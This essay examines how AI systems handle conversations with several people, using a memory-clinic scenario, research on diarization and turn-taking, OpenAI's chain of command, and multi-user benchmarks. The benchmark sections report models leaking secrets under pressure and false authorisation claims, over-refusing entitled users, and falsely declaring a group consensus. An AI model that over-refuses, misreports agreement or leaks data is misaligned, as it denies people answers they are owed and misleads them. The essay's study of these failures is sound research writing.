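Exclusion can hurt even when no words or faces are involved. *Excluded by Robots* (Erel, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) adapted Cyberball, a ball-tossing game that psychologists use to study ostracism. Each of 36 young adults sat at a table with two robots, one like a desk lamp and the other a ball rolling on a dome. A hidden magnet moved the game ball between the three players. Each five-minute game had 39 tosses. A third of the participants received the ball four times, a third 13 times and a third 29 times.

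Those who got it four times reported a worse mood and a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence than those with an equal share, but their self-esteem was not significantly lower. Participants also did a word-recognition task, in which people normally react more slowly to words such as "invisible" than to neutral ones. The excluded group didn't show that delay, which suggests that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Eleven of the 12 described being excluded. One wondered, "maybe I did something wrong", and several were surprised that machines could make them feel anything.

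With 12 people in each group, the size of these effects is uncertain, but a larger experiment found similar ones. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zu asymmetrischen Teamdynamiken in der Mensch-Roboter Kollaboration erschienen* (2026) summarises work by Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier, in which 117 participants considered being included or ostracised by a co-worker in a factory. Ostracism threatened belonging, meaningful existence and, this time, self-esteem. It hurt most when the co-worker was human, less when it was a humanoid robot, and least when it was an industrial robot. People saw exclusion by a human as a sign of dislike, but attributed exclusion by a robot to its mechanics or programming.

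So the objection has some psychological truth. People partly discount a slight from a machine because they think nobody meant it. Beliefs about the speaker have a similar effect in conversations with language models. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers online with a partner whose replies came from either a human or a model. The model's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers labelled them as human.

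The discount is far from total. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue that people expect AI to have little capacity for emotion, but found that its support after small social slights still improved people's well-being. The discount also depends on a person knowing what is speaking and why. In the mock interviews, 22 students thought standing position influenced the robot most, but seven thought the content of their answers did. A man already worried about his memory could easily conclude that the machine has stopped asking him questions because he got something wrong. If he doesn't realise that the voice comes from a machine, he has no reason to discount it.

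### Whether other people follow the machine's lead

Some evidence suggests that a machine's treatment of one person also affects the other people around it. Erel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robotic arm handed out blocks to two people building a tower. When it favoured one of them, the pair built shorter towers and were less satisfied with their teamwork. In another experiment, people changed their answers in a word-matching task to agree with a group of robots. PsyPost's *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* reports that spoken disagreement from a humanlike robot damaged the connection between the people present, but a lamp-like robot's gestures did not.

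Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz add that the effect of a robot's wording on a patient's reputation also appeared in vignettes about dieting, learning to dance and job training. Such impressions can have practical consequences. In a study the researchers cite, doctors were three times as likely to recommend intensive care for a hypothetical patient described as upbeat and courageous as for one described as sad and discouraged.

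But people sometimes resist the machine's lead. In three of Mutlu and colleagues' trials, the addressee was visibly uncomfortable that the robot was ignoring his partner, and passed some of the questions to his partner. In the mock interviews, some students encouraged those the robot had overlooked, or chose a worse position for a second round so that others would get more attention. Arthur's daughter might likewise say "Ask Dad". The reply about copying is plausible, but none of these experiments measured whether people start saying "he" because a machine does.

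### Language models in groups

Recent systems can adjust their wording to a group, although it isn't clear that people notice. Müller and colleagues tested this at a museum in Bonn with a robot and an on-screen character. Both used the language model LLaMA 3 to answer questions outside their prepared material. Cameras detected whether a visitor was alone, and the system addressed groups with either the singular or the plural German "you". Among 188 visitors, the plural made no significant difference to satisfaction with either the robot or the character.

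The questionnaire results are weak evidence that address doesn't matter, because they measure whether the conversation was pleasant and competent, not whether anyone felt left out. The visitor who filled in the questionnaire may also have been the one talking. Plural address includes everyone at once, so it leaves unclear whether Arthur or his daughter should answer.

Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026), in *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, had a language model decide after each turn whether one of two robots should join a discussion among students, and explain each decision. The reasons given in 610 explanations were mostly participation, agreement and keeping the conversation going. This is encouraging, but a model that gives inclusion as its reason for speaking may still leave someone out, and its explanation may not describe what produced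 the decision.

### From a ball game to a memory clinic

Most participants in these experiments were students or other young adults who spent minutes with an unfamiliar machine and could then go home. Erel and colleagues call for studies with older people. Research on exclusion by humans has a similar weakness. Büttner, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Ostracism in Everyday Life* that psychologists have rarely studied ostracism in natural settings. They describe their own work, which collected reports from people's daily lives, as among the first to do so.

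Being left out also differs from being discussed. In the gaze, interview and ball-game experiments, the excluded person was not the subject of the conversation. A patient who hears an AI tell his daughter about his failing memory might be hurt more than a student left out of a robot travel agent's question about Istanbul. He might also be hurt less, if he expects a clinic to discuss him and trusts the daughter beside him.

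The findings about feelings are therefore hard to apply to illness or family life. Someone who lives with a care device may stop minding its clumsiness, or a small slight repeated every morning may wear him down. A daughter who learns to answer for her father may also keep doing it after the device is switched off, whereas an awkward moment between strangers ends with the experiment.

The findings about turns probably carry over better, because they don't depend on how anyone feels about the machine. If anything, the effect should be stronger for people who are ill. Students who could easily have interrupted the robot waited for it to look at them, and a man who needs ten seconds to find a word has much less chance of interrupting. Losing turns can also hurt a job applicant who dismisses the robot as badly programmed, because if she gets only one question out of eight, the employer has less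 to judge her on.

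## Can an AI tell who is speaking, to whom and about whom?

The clinic's software has to recognize Arthur's voice before it can give him a turn or wait while he looks for a word. It also has to determine whether he is talking to his daughter, the neurologist or the software itself. Engineers usually divide this work into steps that rely on earlier ones, so an early mistake can lead the software to make a confident statement about the wrong person.

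### Hearing speech and dividing it up

The first step is to detect speech. A voice activity detector distinguishes speech from silence, coughs and traffic, though it can miss people altogether. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) points out that the detector's output does not indicate whom the speaker is addressing.

*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes six days of running talking robots in a pavilion at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, amid thousands of visitors, other exhibits and occasional heavy rain. Software cleaned up the sound from a ring of microphones, and the robots understood people most of the time. In a laboratory pilot, the software got about 7 per cent of characters wrong, with or without background noise, but the pilot had only one speaker. The team collected no data at the Expo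 for privacy reasons, so the error rate there is unknown.

They noticed two main causes of failure. Some people spoke too quietly, and others turned to talk to a second robot, whose microphones were not in use. Both could easily happen in a clinic, because Parkinson's disease often weakens the voice and Arthur will naturally turn towards his daughter. The robot also listened only to people within two metres, which might exclude a relative sitting in the corner. Accents and slurred speech cause most of their errors later, when the software converts sound into words, because speech recognisers are usually trained on recordings with few such voices.

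The next step, diarization, splits the recording into stretches of speech and assigns each to a speaker, labelled at this point only as "speaker 1" or "speaker 2". The software typically turns each stretch into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then groups stretches with similar numbers. Researchers calculate the error rate by adding up the time in which the software missed speech, detected speech that wasn't there or chose the wrong speaker, and dividing by the total speech time.

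Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026), in *BEARING*, report this error rate for AMI, a widely used collection of recorded meetings, most of them among four people. A program that processed each recording afterwards had an error rate of 18.8 per cent. A different program, working live, had an error rate of 26.5 per cent when it could wait five seconds before each decision and 31 per cent when it could wait only half a second. Shortening the wait raised the error rate less in a second collection, where people talked over each other much less. So a scribe that drafts its note after the visit has an easier task than a device that must answer at once.

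Speakers are hard to identify when they talk over each other, because the software has to describe two voices at once, and when a remark is very short, because it contains so little of the speaker's voice. A companion's whispered correction may be both short and overlapping, and if the software attributes it to the patient, it becomes part of his own account.

### Putting names to voices

The system then has to match a label such as "Speaker 2" to a name such as "Arthur". Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot*, tested this with 30 young adults, who talked in pairs with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Each participant first read a sentence aloud to give the software a sample of their voice. In group conversation, voice recognition identified the right person for only 18.4 per cent of utterances. It gave no name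 for 77 per cent and a wrong one for 4.5 per cent. Face recognition was right 80 per cent of the time, but when it failed it nearly always named the wrong person. In a medical record, a missing name is better than a wrong one because somebody can fill it in.

A patient who has lost much of his speech after a stroke may be unable to read a sentence aloud for the voice sample, and his voice may sound different when he is tired.

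Software can also use the direction a sound comes from. Lobandi and colleagues marked that direction on video images and gave them to a model that reads both pictures and text. The model then named the right speaker for 74 per cent of utterances, up from 54 per cent. Direction is less helpful when people sit close together. When two people talked at once and were less than 15 degrees apart as seen from the device, software using direction alone picked the right face for 59 per cent of speech segments. Software using lip movement picked the right face for 95 per cent, but this works only if the camera can see both faces.

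The first minutes are risky too. When the software had to learn from the meeting itself which direction went with which face, it did worse after one minute than video alone. It had linked 78 per cent of the directions it had learned to the wrong person, because only two or three people had spoken. After five minutes it did better than video alone, but some medical visits are not much longer than that.

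### Everyone in one "user" message

The words and their labels then go to a language model. To fit the single "user" role, developers put several people's words into one message, with a name in front of each line. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, had to do this for all 26 models they tested. They marked the speaker in three ways: a name and a colon, a name and "says", and tags around the words. The format made little difference in a test of whether models kept restricted information from people without access. Whether the name is correct matters much more than how it is formatted.

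Suppose the neurologist asks about life at home, and the software labels the daughter's reply as Arthur's. The model receives the labels and words below as three lines of text in one message. It does not receive the first column.

| Who really spoke | Label in the message | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | Neurologist | "Any accidents at home?" |
| Daughter | Arthur | "Left the gas on again last week." |
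| Arthur | Arthur | "No, I didn't." |

Suppose a daughter complains that her father, Arthur, left the gas on, and he disputes it. If her complaint is labelled as his, Arthur seems to admit it and then deny it a moment later, which in a memory clinic looks like a symptom. The words alone don't reveal the mistake, so a scribe could copy the admission into the note. In another conversation, the same kind of error could lead an AI to treat one person's instruction as if it came from someone with different authority.

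Yang and colleagues also describe a format that gives each user a separate role. It might help a model tell people apart, but it wouldn't help here, because the daughter's words would appear under Arthur's role.

### Working out whom somebody is talking to

Addressee detection means working out to whom an utterance was directed, including whether it was meant for the machine. Wake words such as "Alexa" help only with detecting speech meant for the machine. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* reports that their precision is above 99 per cent in controlled conditions, but people have to repeat them before every request, and may say them while talking about the device. Without a wake word, the software has to rely on names, the content of the conversation, who spoke last, and where the speaker is looking.

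*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used the AMI meetings to compare models with people. For each utterance, both had to choose the addressee from the four participants, the group, or nobody in particular. On a sample of 347 utterances, people got 66.6 per cent right and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 61.4 per cent. Always answering "group" would have scored 28.4 per cent. On the full set of 4,051 utterances, where a larger share of remarks were to the whole group, Gemini scored 55.7 per cent, against 47.6 per cent for always answering "group".

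The human score is probably too low, because the judges were not native English speakers and watched strangers on video in five-minute clips. Companies have also released stronger models since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025.

The experiment is more useful for showing what the model relied on. Without the earlier conversation, its accuracy fell to 38.3 per cent. Without sound and video, it scored 59.6 per cent, so it was working mostly from the transcript. It improved slightly, to 64.1 per cent, when the researchers told it in words where the speaker was looking, which suggests it had not picked this up from the video. With automatic transcripts that got about a quarter of the words wrong, the model still scored 59.9 per cent, partly because many of the errors were missing "ums". But everyone wore a headset, so the speech-recognition software did not have to separate voices picked up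 by one microphone on a desk.

Lobandi and colleagues got similar results with a newer open model. Every method they tried scored around 50 to 60 per cent at identifying addressees. When a speaker was addressing one person, a simple rule based on turns and attention found the right person 79 per cent of the time. The difficulty was telling whether the speaker meant one person or everybody. Speakers looked at their addressee in only 45 per cent of the utterances meant for one person.

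When the neurologist asks "How have things been at home?", the question could be for Arthur, his daughter or both, and the neurologist may not have decided. In *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Mori, Inoue and colleagues found that models too often predicted a single next speaker when several people could have answered. Telling the models the rules of turn-taking reduced this bias. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026) proposes levels of address instead of all-or-nothing labels. Levels would suit cases like that of the nurse who tells a colleague about visiting hours loudly enough for the visitor to hear.

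Models can also rely too much on the direction of a speaker's head. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) used 40 program-generated conversations between two people and an AI agent in a virtual room. Some lines were deliberately ambiguous, such as "What time does that place close?" When one model was told in text that the speaker was facing the intended addressee, its accuracy on these lines rose from 56 to 99.5 per cent. When it was told that the speaker was facing somebody else, its accuracy fell from 55 to 9.2 per cent. A warning that head direction could be misleading helped only modestly.

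The wording was deliberately ambiguous, so the models had little besides head direction to go on, and it was reasonable to rely on it. In a consulting room, though, head direction would often be misleading. The wife in Rome who answered for her husband after his tongue surgery looked at him while she answered the doctor. Software that followed her gaze would wrongly identify her husband as the person she was talking to.

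### Who is "he"?

"You" refers to the addressee, so software that misidentifies the addressee also misidentifies whom the sentence is about. If the neurologist says "You look exhausted" to Arthur's daughter and the software identifies Arthur as the addressee, it records her exhaustion as his symptom.

People also change addressee mid-sentence, as in "He can't manage the stairs, can you, Dad?" The first half is addressed to the neurologist and the second to Arthur, who is both "he" and "you". Fukuda and colleagues gave each utterance only one label, and used "group" if the original annotators had marked more than one addressee. Under that rule, this sentence would be labelled "group", even though each half is addressed to one person.

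Whom "he" or "she" refers to depends on who has been mentioned, whom the speaker is pointing at and which people the listener knows about. If Arthur is the only man in the room but his daughter has been talking about her absent brother, "He drinks far too much" is about the brother. A system that matched "he" to the only man it could see would wrongly attribute the drinking to Arthur. Al-Ratrout and colleagues cite research in which models that process video tracked characters poorly and often relied on crude cues such as gender.

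Neither Fukuda and colleagues nor Lobandi and colleagues scored pronouns, so their accuracy figures don't cover this step. When the daughter tells the neurologist that he drinks, a system could identify both the speaker and the addressee correctly and still be wrong about who "he" is.

### Deciding whether to speak

Many voice systems treat a long enough silence as the end of a turn. *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) explains why this works poorly. People typically leave gaps of 100 to 300 milliseconds between turns but need 600 to 1,500 milliseconds to prepare something to say, so they must predict when the other person will finish. The paper extends a method for making such predictions to three-person conversations. *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation* (2026) adds that gaze helps show when a listener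 is ready to speak, even in noise.

Any fixed silence threshold disadvantages people with impaired speech. The Furhat robot started speaking if the last speaker looked at it or if nobody had spoken for a while. If Arthur had looked at such a robot while searching for a word, he would have met both conditions, and the robot would have interrupted him.

Other researchers have tested how well language models make the decision from a transcript. *Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) drew about 120,000 decision points from design meetings, the sitcom *Friends* and company earnings calls. At each pause, a model had to decide whether a particular participant should talk. The best model without extra training, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 64 per cent on the earnings calls and about 61 per cent on the other two sets, against 50 per cent for guessing. Extra training improved smaller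 models by up to 23 percentage points.

One category covers participants whom others mention without expecting an answer. As Bhagtani and colleagues put it, "being talked about is not the same as being talked to". In this category, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly chose silence in 54 per cent of cases from the meetings and 34 per cent from *Friends*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 32 and 19 per cent respectively.

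These low scores are not as bad as they look, because three human judges averaged only 28 per cent on a sample from *Friends*. The labels are based on who spoke next, which is a poor guide to who should have spoken. In one example, Chandler says "Get there faster Joey!" and Joey gasps in understanding, but Joey is labelled as mentioned and not addressed because Chandler also has the next line. The category is also misleading for people like Arthur. An assistant that hears its name in passing should usually keep quiet, but a man who hears that he has been getting lost may badly want to reply.

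A system that speaks less often will also miss more of the moments when it should speak. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off using 16,000 conversations written by language models. Before training, the open model Llama 3.1 8B spoke on 73 per cent of the turns when it should have been silent. Training on examples cut this to 4 per cent, but the model then missed 52 per cent of the turns when it should have spoken. Further training with rewards and penalties cut misses to 19 per cent but raised interruptions to 23 per cent.

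The right balance depends on what the system is for. A warning about a drug interaction may justify an interruption, while a reminder about parking doesn't. The interruption rate also counts cutting off a fluent speaker the same as cutting off someone still searching for a word.

Naming the assistant makes it easier for it to decide whether to respond, at least if it has a good transcript. For *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 pairs of synthetic spoken conversations in which somebody asks an assistant for help, using its name in only one version of each pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from transcripts that identified each speaker, responded 64 percentage points more often when the request included the name. Eight open speech systems, which heard only the audio, showed no significant difference. Some talked often but answered wrongly or failed to keep quiet when they should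 have. The voices were computer-generated, so the results can't show how these systems would cope with a patient's slurred speech.

Once a system decides to speak, it must choose whom to address. In Abbo and colleagues' study, the robot chose correctly 79.3 per cent of the time in group conversation, and 92.6 per cent when its two partners were having separate conversations with it. Most errors occurred when the robot tried to include both people in one reply. For example, it answered one person's remark about roller coasters and then asked the other by name whether they liked fast rides too, but its gaze and body language didn't fully reflect the change of addressee. Sixty per cent of participants said the robot had interrupted or talked over them or their partner in the group conversation. The robot used GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably choose its words better, but that alone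 would not make the robot turn its head at the right moment.

### Knowing that the subject can hear

These turn-taking tests measure whether a system speaks at the right time, not whether it knows that the person it is describing can hear it. The "mentioned but not addressed" category in Bhagtani and colleagues' test comes close to measuring this, but there the model plays the participant being discussed.

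A second experiment by Al-Ratrout and colleagues is closer to Arthur's situation. One person asks the agent about the other, who is also in the virtual room. Giving the agent profiles of both people improved its answers, but also led it to use more details that the person being discussed had not mentioned in the conversation. In the worst case, such details appeared in 45.3 per cent of a model's answers.

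That experiment measures what the agent discloses, not whether it takes account of a listener. An agent could reveal nothing confidential from Arthur's file and still tell his daughter, in front of him, that men in his condition usually get worse. A direct test would be to ask the agent the same question about Arthur twice, once with him in the room and once after he has left, and compare the answers. In a realistic version, the agent would be left to detect from sound or video that he had gone, because people in a clinic don't usually tell the software when a patient leaves the room.

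## Whose instructions count when several people are present?

Software that could always identify who was speaking, to whom and about whom would still need a rule for conflicting instructions. Suppose the clinic has set up its software to go over the neurologist's advice aloud at the end of each visit. Today the neurologist has advised Arthur to stop driving. While he looks for his coat, his daughter murmurs to the device, "Don't bring up driving with him." She may want to spare him a shock, or to tell him herself at home. The software can't follow both the clinic's instruction and hers, and Arthur, whom both concern, hasn't given one.

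### OpenAI's chain of command

One way to settle such conflicts is to rank the sources of instructions in advance. Some AI developers call this ranking a principal hierarchy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its ranking the "chain of command" and publishes it in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The edition of 27 October 2025 lists five levels of authority, followed by a category of content that has no authority (OpenAI, 2025).

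| Level | Source | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec alone; nobody can override it | Don't give out private information about people |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds | Special rules for a particular product or age group |
| Developer | The customer who builds a product on the model | "Go over the neurologist's advice at the end" |
| User | Whoever uses the product | "Don't bring up driving with him", if the daughter counts as a user |
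| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context alone can override | Don't talk down to people |
| No authority | Quoted text, files, images, audio, output from other programs | A letter from Arthur's family doctor |

The developer in this case is probably the firm that supplies the software, and the clinic's settings reach the model through that firm. The neurologist is a user, like anyone else allowed to speak to the device, unless the developer gives her more authority.

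OpenAI wants the model to collect every instruction that might apply and give each one the level of the message or section that contains it. The model should then discard any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. If two root rules conflict, it should do nothing. Ranking instructions by the kind of message that contains them works well as long as each kind of message comes from one party.

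OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the chain of command among the main changes of August 2026, which mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's limits. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. It includes an updated chain of command and a new subsection on using context, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

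One of the five values in the new edition is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect. Arthur is plainly one of those people, so the model should consider him, but this value doesn't give him the authority to instruct the model.

### Several voices and one "user"

The ranking places users below developers but doesn't place one user above another. OpenAI also describes the "user" role as a "catch-all" for data that a developer wants to give the model, so the role isn't limited to people. A single user message can contain several people's words.

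One of OpenAI's examples comes close to this problem. A voice assistant is explaining the colours of the sky when the user calls out, "See you later, Terry!" The assistant stops to listen. The user apologises, says the remark was for somebody else and asks it to continue, and the assistant should then pick up where it left off. The example comes from the 2025 guidance on conversational style, much of which OpenAI retired in October 2026.

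The example is an easy case because the user clears up the confusion and Terry never speaks. If Terry had called back, "Bye, and turn the heating off!", he might have been talking to the user or to the device, and he might not have had the authority to give the device instructions. The example deals with a remark that wasn't meant for the assistant, so it leaves open what the assistant should do when someone without that authority does address it.

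Terry's authority also depends on how his words reach the model. OpenAI describes two voice systems. In one, a separate program turns speech into text before the model receives it. If that program transcribes Terry too, his words may appear in a user message and carry a user's authority. In the other, the model receives the audio directly, and the Spec gives audio no authority, so Terry's words would count only as information. Read literally, that rule would also deny the user authority whenever she spoke aloud, which OpenAI can't have intended. In OpenAI's design, the application, not the model, assigns the roles that determine whose voice counts.

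The 2025 Spec offers some help. When it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. It should also consider what third parties would plausibly want. In another example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and OpenAI prefers an answer that preserves a child's belief, because a parent may be listening with a child. So the model should sometimes allow for the possibility that someone who hasn't spoken is listening.

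Both ideas cause problems when the software speaks over the clinic's loudspeaker. If it asks the daughter, "Do you want me to leave out the advice about driving?", Arthur hears that there is advice about driving. If it imagines that Arthur is listening and says nothing about driving, it has done what she asked without checking whether she has the right to ask for that.

### A formula for several principals

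Yang and colleagues treat each user as a principal in his or her own right. In their formulation, the AI should choose the action that does the most good for all its principals together, within fixed limits:

**maximise Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ) over all actions a in A, subject to a ∈ F(C-share, Π)**

The sum runs over the users, numbered from i = 1 to N.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
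| a, A | One action, and the set of all possible actions | Mentioning driving, or leaving it out |
| N | The number of users | Three, if everybody counts |
| wᵢ | The priority weight of user i, zero or more, which somebody sets from outside | How much the daughter's wishes count |
| Uᵢ | How good the action is for user i, including success at the task, privacy and preferences | How well silence suits her |
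| Cᵢ | The private context of user i | What Arthur has told only the clinic |
| pᵢ | The authority level of user i | Neurologist, relative or patient |
| C-share | Information that the authorised participants share | The appointment time |
| Π | The explicit policy on rank and access | The clinic's rules |
| F | The actions that the policy permits | Everything those rules allow |

The policy imposes two kinds of limit. The precedence limit bars the AI from fulfilling a lower-ranking person's request over a conflicting one from someone who ranks higher. The access limit allows it to reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

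As an invented example, suppose the neurologist has a weight of 3, the daughter 2 and Arthur 1, and each gets a value of 1 from the outcome they prefer and 0 from the other. The neurologist and Arthur want the software to mention driving and the daughter doesn't, so mentioning it scores 4 and silence scores 2. If the neurologist leaves and the software stops counting her, silence scores higher, by 2 to 1. Silence also scores higher, by 6 to 4, if she stays and two more relatives, each with a weight of 2, arrive and agree with the daughter. The precedence limit would prevent this second result, because no number of relatives could then override the neurologist.

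If Arthur isn't a user, he has no term in the sum, so his interests count only if someone else's preferences include them or the policy protects him. The formula is useful because it makes these choices visible, but it gives no method for making them. Yang and colleagues test only cases in which the weights and rules are fixed beforehand, and leave the general question of how to weigh preferences to later work.

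### Testing 26 models

The Muses-Bench benchmark has three parts. In the first, colleagues of different rank make requests that may conflict. For example, a chief executive might want to halt work on a new model while an engineer wants to continue and blog about it. The AI has to decide which requests it should accept and then carry them out. In the second, it guards confidential information, such as a salary database, from people who pressure it, falsely claim authorisation or use role-play. In the third, it has to find out when everybody is free and arrange a meeting.

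Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the instructions conflicted. Accuracy fell from 86 to 62 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. For GLM-5.3, an open model with the best average across the benchmark, it fell only from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent.

Selecting the right requests and carrying them out were separate skills. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 out of 100 for selection and 57.9 for execution, while Grok 3 Mini scored 68.2 for selection and 88.4 for execution. Grok 3 Mini's pattern would be more worrying in a clinic, because such a model may competently carry out the wrong person's request.

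Models generally protected privacy less well as conversations went on. Claude 3.5 Haiku's privacy score dropped from 97 in the first round to 82 by the fifth. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 to 91.1 by the tenth. The simulated users were often trying to trick the AI, but an anxious relative who asks about the same test result in five different ways could unintentionally put it under similar pressure.

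Some models protected secrets by refusing too many requests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness to people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more useful, at 84.1, but leaked more, with a privacy score of 91.1. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for usefulness, so a model can be both discreet and helpful. A clinic that chose by privacy score alone would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, which might then refuse to tell Arthur his own results.

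Scheduling meetings was the hardest part. Even GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 80.1 per cent of cases, and some weaker models committed to a time before asking everyone. Llama 3 70B once declared a consensus although a participant had said the time didn't work for them. An AI that does the same in a family discussion might report that "the family has agreed" when Arthur has objected.

All the people in the benchmark are fictional, and another language model plays them in the privacy and meeting tests. Human raters gave a sample of 60 cases from those two tests an average plausibility score of 4.18 out of 5. But the cases depict office life, where, unlike in a family, an organisation chart usually shows who outranks whom.

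A larger difference from the clinic is that each user in Muses-Bench talks to the AI in a private session and receives a separate reply. When the AI refuses to give an engineer a colleague's salary, the colleague doesn't hear the question. In the consulting room, everyone hears both the request and the refusal. A model that scores 100 for privacy on this benchmark could still tell the daughter, "I can't discuss the driving assessment with you." That may be a correct reply to her, but Arthur would learn from it that there is a driving assessment.

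### How other people get drawn in

Chen and colleagues' review also covers people who never use the assistant, and identifies five ways other people become involved. Several people may share the same assistant, as a family does with a smart speaker. One person's assistant may contact other people, for example to negotiate on that person's behalf. Separate users may depend on the same underlying system that users don't see. In one case, two people running the same program in separate sessions shared a temporary data store that didn't distinguish between them. An assistant may also find information about other people in its user's email or documents. Finally, its microphones or cameras may pick up people nearby, or those people may hear what it says.

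Arthur could be involved through either or both of the last two pathways, since his daughter's messages describe him and the device picks up his voice. Researchers have paid these pathways much less attention. Of the 123 roles that additional people played in the reviewed cases, 100 involved dealing directly with an assistant, 15 involved sensing or exposure to its output, and 8 involved information in somebody else's files.

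The review also sorts the risks into five domains, two of which are closely related to authority. One is errors about who is speaking and whose turn it is. In some cases studied, software mistook a nearby voice for its user's, so a stranger could change a request already under way. The other is the leaking of one person's information to another. In one study, models leaked more in group conversations than in comparable private ones, and a single leak could reach several people at once.

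About four-fifths of the review's risk cases came from user studies, experiments or other tests, and the rest from conceptual argument. Chen and colleagues rejected 65 studies because they didn't establish a specific risk, so the review can't show how often shared assistants work without trouble. It finds that proposed remedies cover the risks unevenly and leave some unaddressed. Chen and colleagues want rules that adapt as people's roles change, and assistants that keep each person's information separate throughout a conversation. Changing roles matter in Arthur's visit because his daughter is at different moments a source of information, a patient's relative and, briefly, somebody giving orders.

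### Taking the decision away from the model

If language models are unreliable judges of authority, one answer is to surround them with ordinary software that enforces the rules, as *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) proposes. The paper argues that an organisation can write down who may see what and whose instructions come first. A program can then look up these rules, whereas a model might be persuaded to ignore them.

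The system has four parts. A "Gatekeeper" looks up each person's permissions before the model produces anything. A "Mediator" compares the requests with the ranking and decides whether to grant each one or refuse it and offer an alternative. A separate "Worker" writes the reply to each person, using only that person's material and the information everybody shares, so one user can't slip instructions into another's conversation. Before the replies go out, a "ComplianceChecker" replaces any that contain forbidden information with a refusal.

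Fan and colleagues tried this with four models on two parts of Muses-Bench. The method protected restricted information against every type of attack tested. Usefulness also rose by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy in following instructions improved by up to 48.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that much of the trade-off between secrecy and usefulness comes from leaving the decision to the model.

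The clinic would find it hard to copy the design. The Workers write a separate reply for each person, but a loudspeaker gives everyone the same one. If a sentence is fit for the neurologist but not for the daughter, the clinic can't say it aloud, even if the software has kept their files separate. The final check also searches replies for listed words and phrases. It would catch "driving" if the clinic had listed the word, but it could miss "Your daughter will be taking you to the shops from now on." The whole system also depends on a correct list of who is entitled to what, so if that list omitted Arthur, the system would consistently leave him out.

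### Four ways to mishandle the daughter's request

Software that allows for only one user has to pick someone, and the easiest pick is whoever the microphone picks up best. Arthur speaks softly and his daughter is sitting beside the desk, so the software treats her as the user and gives her request, "Don't bring up driving with him", a user's authority. If the clinic's settings require the software to cover all the neurologist's advice, they take precedence over her request and it will mention driving anyway. But if the settings call only for "a short, helpful summary", her request doesn't clearly conflict with them, so the software leaves driving out and Arthur may drive home. Using a transcript wouldn't necessarily remove the bias, because Yang and colleagues warn that models may favour assertive wording or whoever appears most often.

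If the software records everybody under one label without names, two users appear to be one person. It receives the daughter's instruction, "Don't bring up driving with him", followed by her father Arthur's question, "Can I still drive to the bowls club?" These look like messages from one person who wants advice about their own driving and wants to keep it from some man. The software might well answer the question frankly and then promise Arthur not to tell the man, who is Arthur himself. It can't weigh the daughter's wishes against her father's because it can't tell that they disagree.

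Correct names don't stop the last speaker's instructions from taking priority. OpenAI's rule that a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level is sensible for one person, who may ask for an Italian restaurant and then decide on Thai. But if Arthur and his daughter are both users, the rule lets them cancel each other's instructions. She asks the software not to mention driving, he asks what the doctor said about the car, and it starts to tell him. She repeats her request and it stops. Arthur should get an answer, so the rule briefly gives a good result, but only because he spoke after her. Over a whole visit, it gives an advantage to people who speak quickly and don't mind interrupting.

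Under the 2025 Spec, when a model is working on a task with agreed limits, only the original user or developer can change those limits. This is a partial safeguard. It would stop a passer-by from taking over, but it would also give lasting control to whoever set the task first. At this point in the visit, that person is more likely to be Arthur's daughter than Arthur.

The software could avoid all these quarrels by accepting instructions only from the neurologist, but then it would treat the subject as data. When Arthur says, "I want to know about the car", the software records this as something a patient said. It may note that he seems preoccupied with driving, and may even take his wish into account, as it would any third party's, but it doesn't treat his words as a request that it has to answer or refuse. It also ignores the daughter's instruction, which is the right result in this case.

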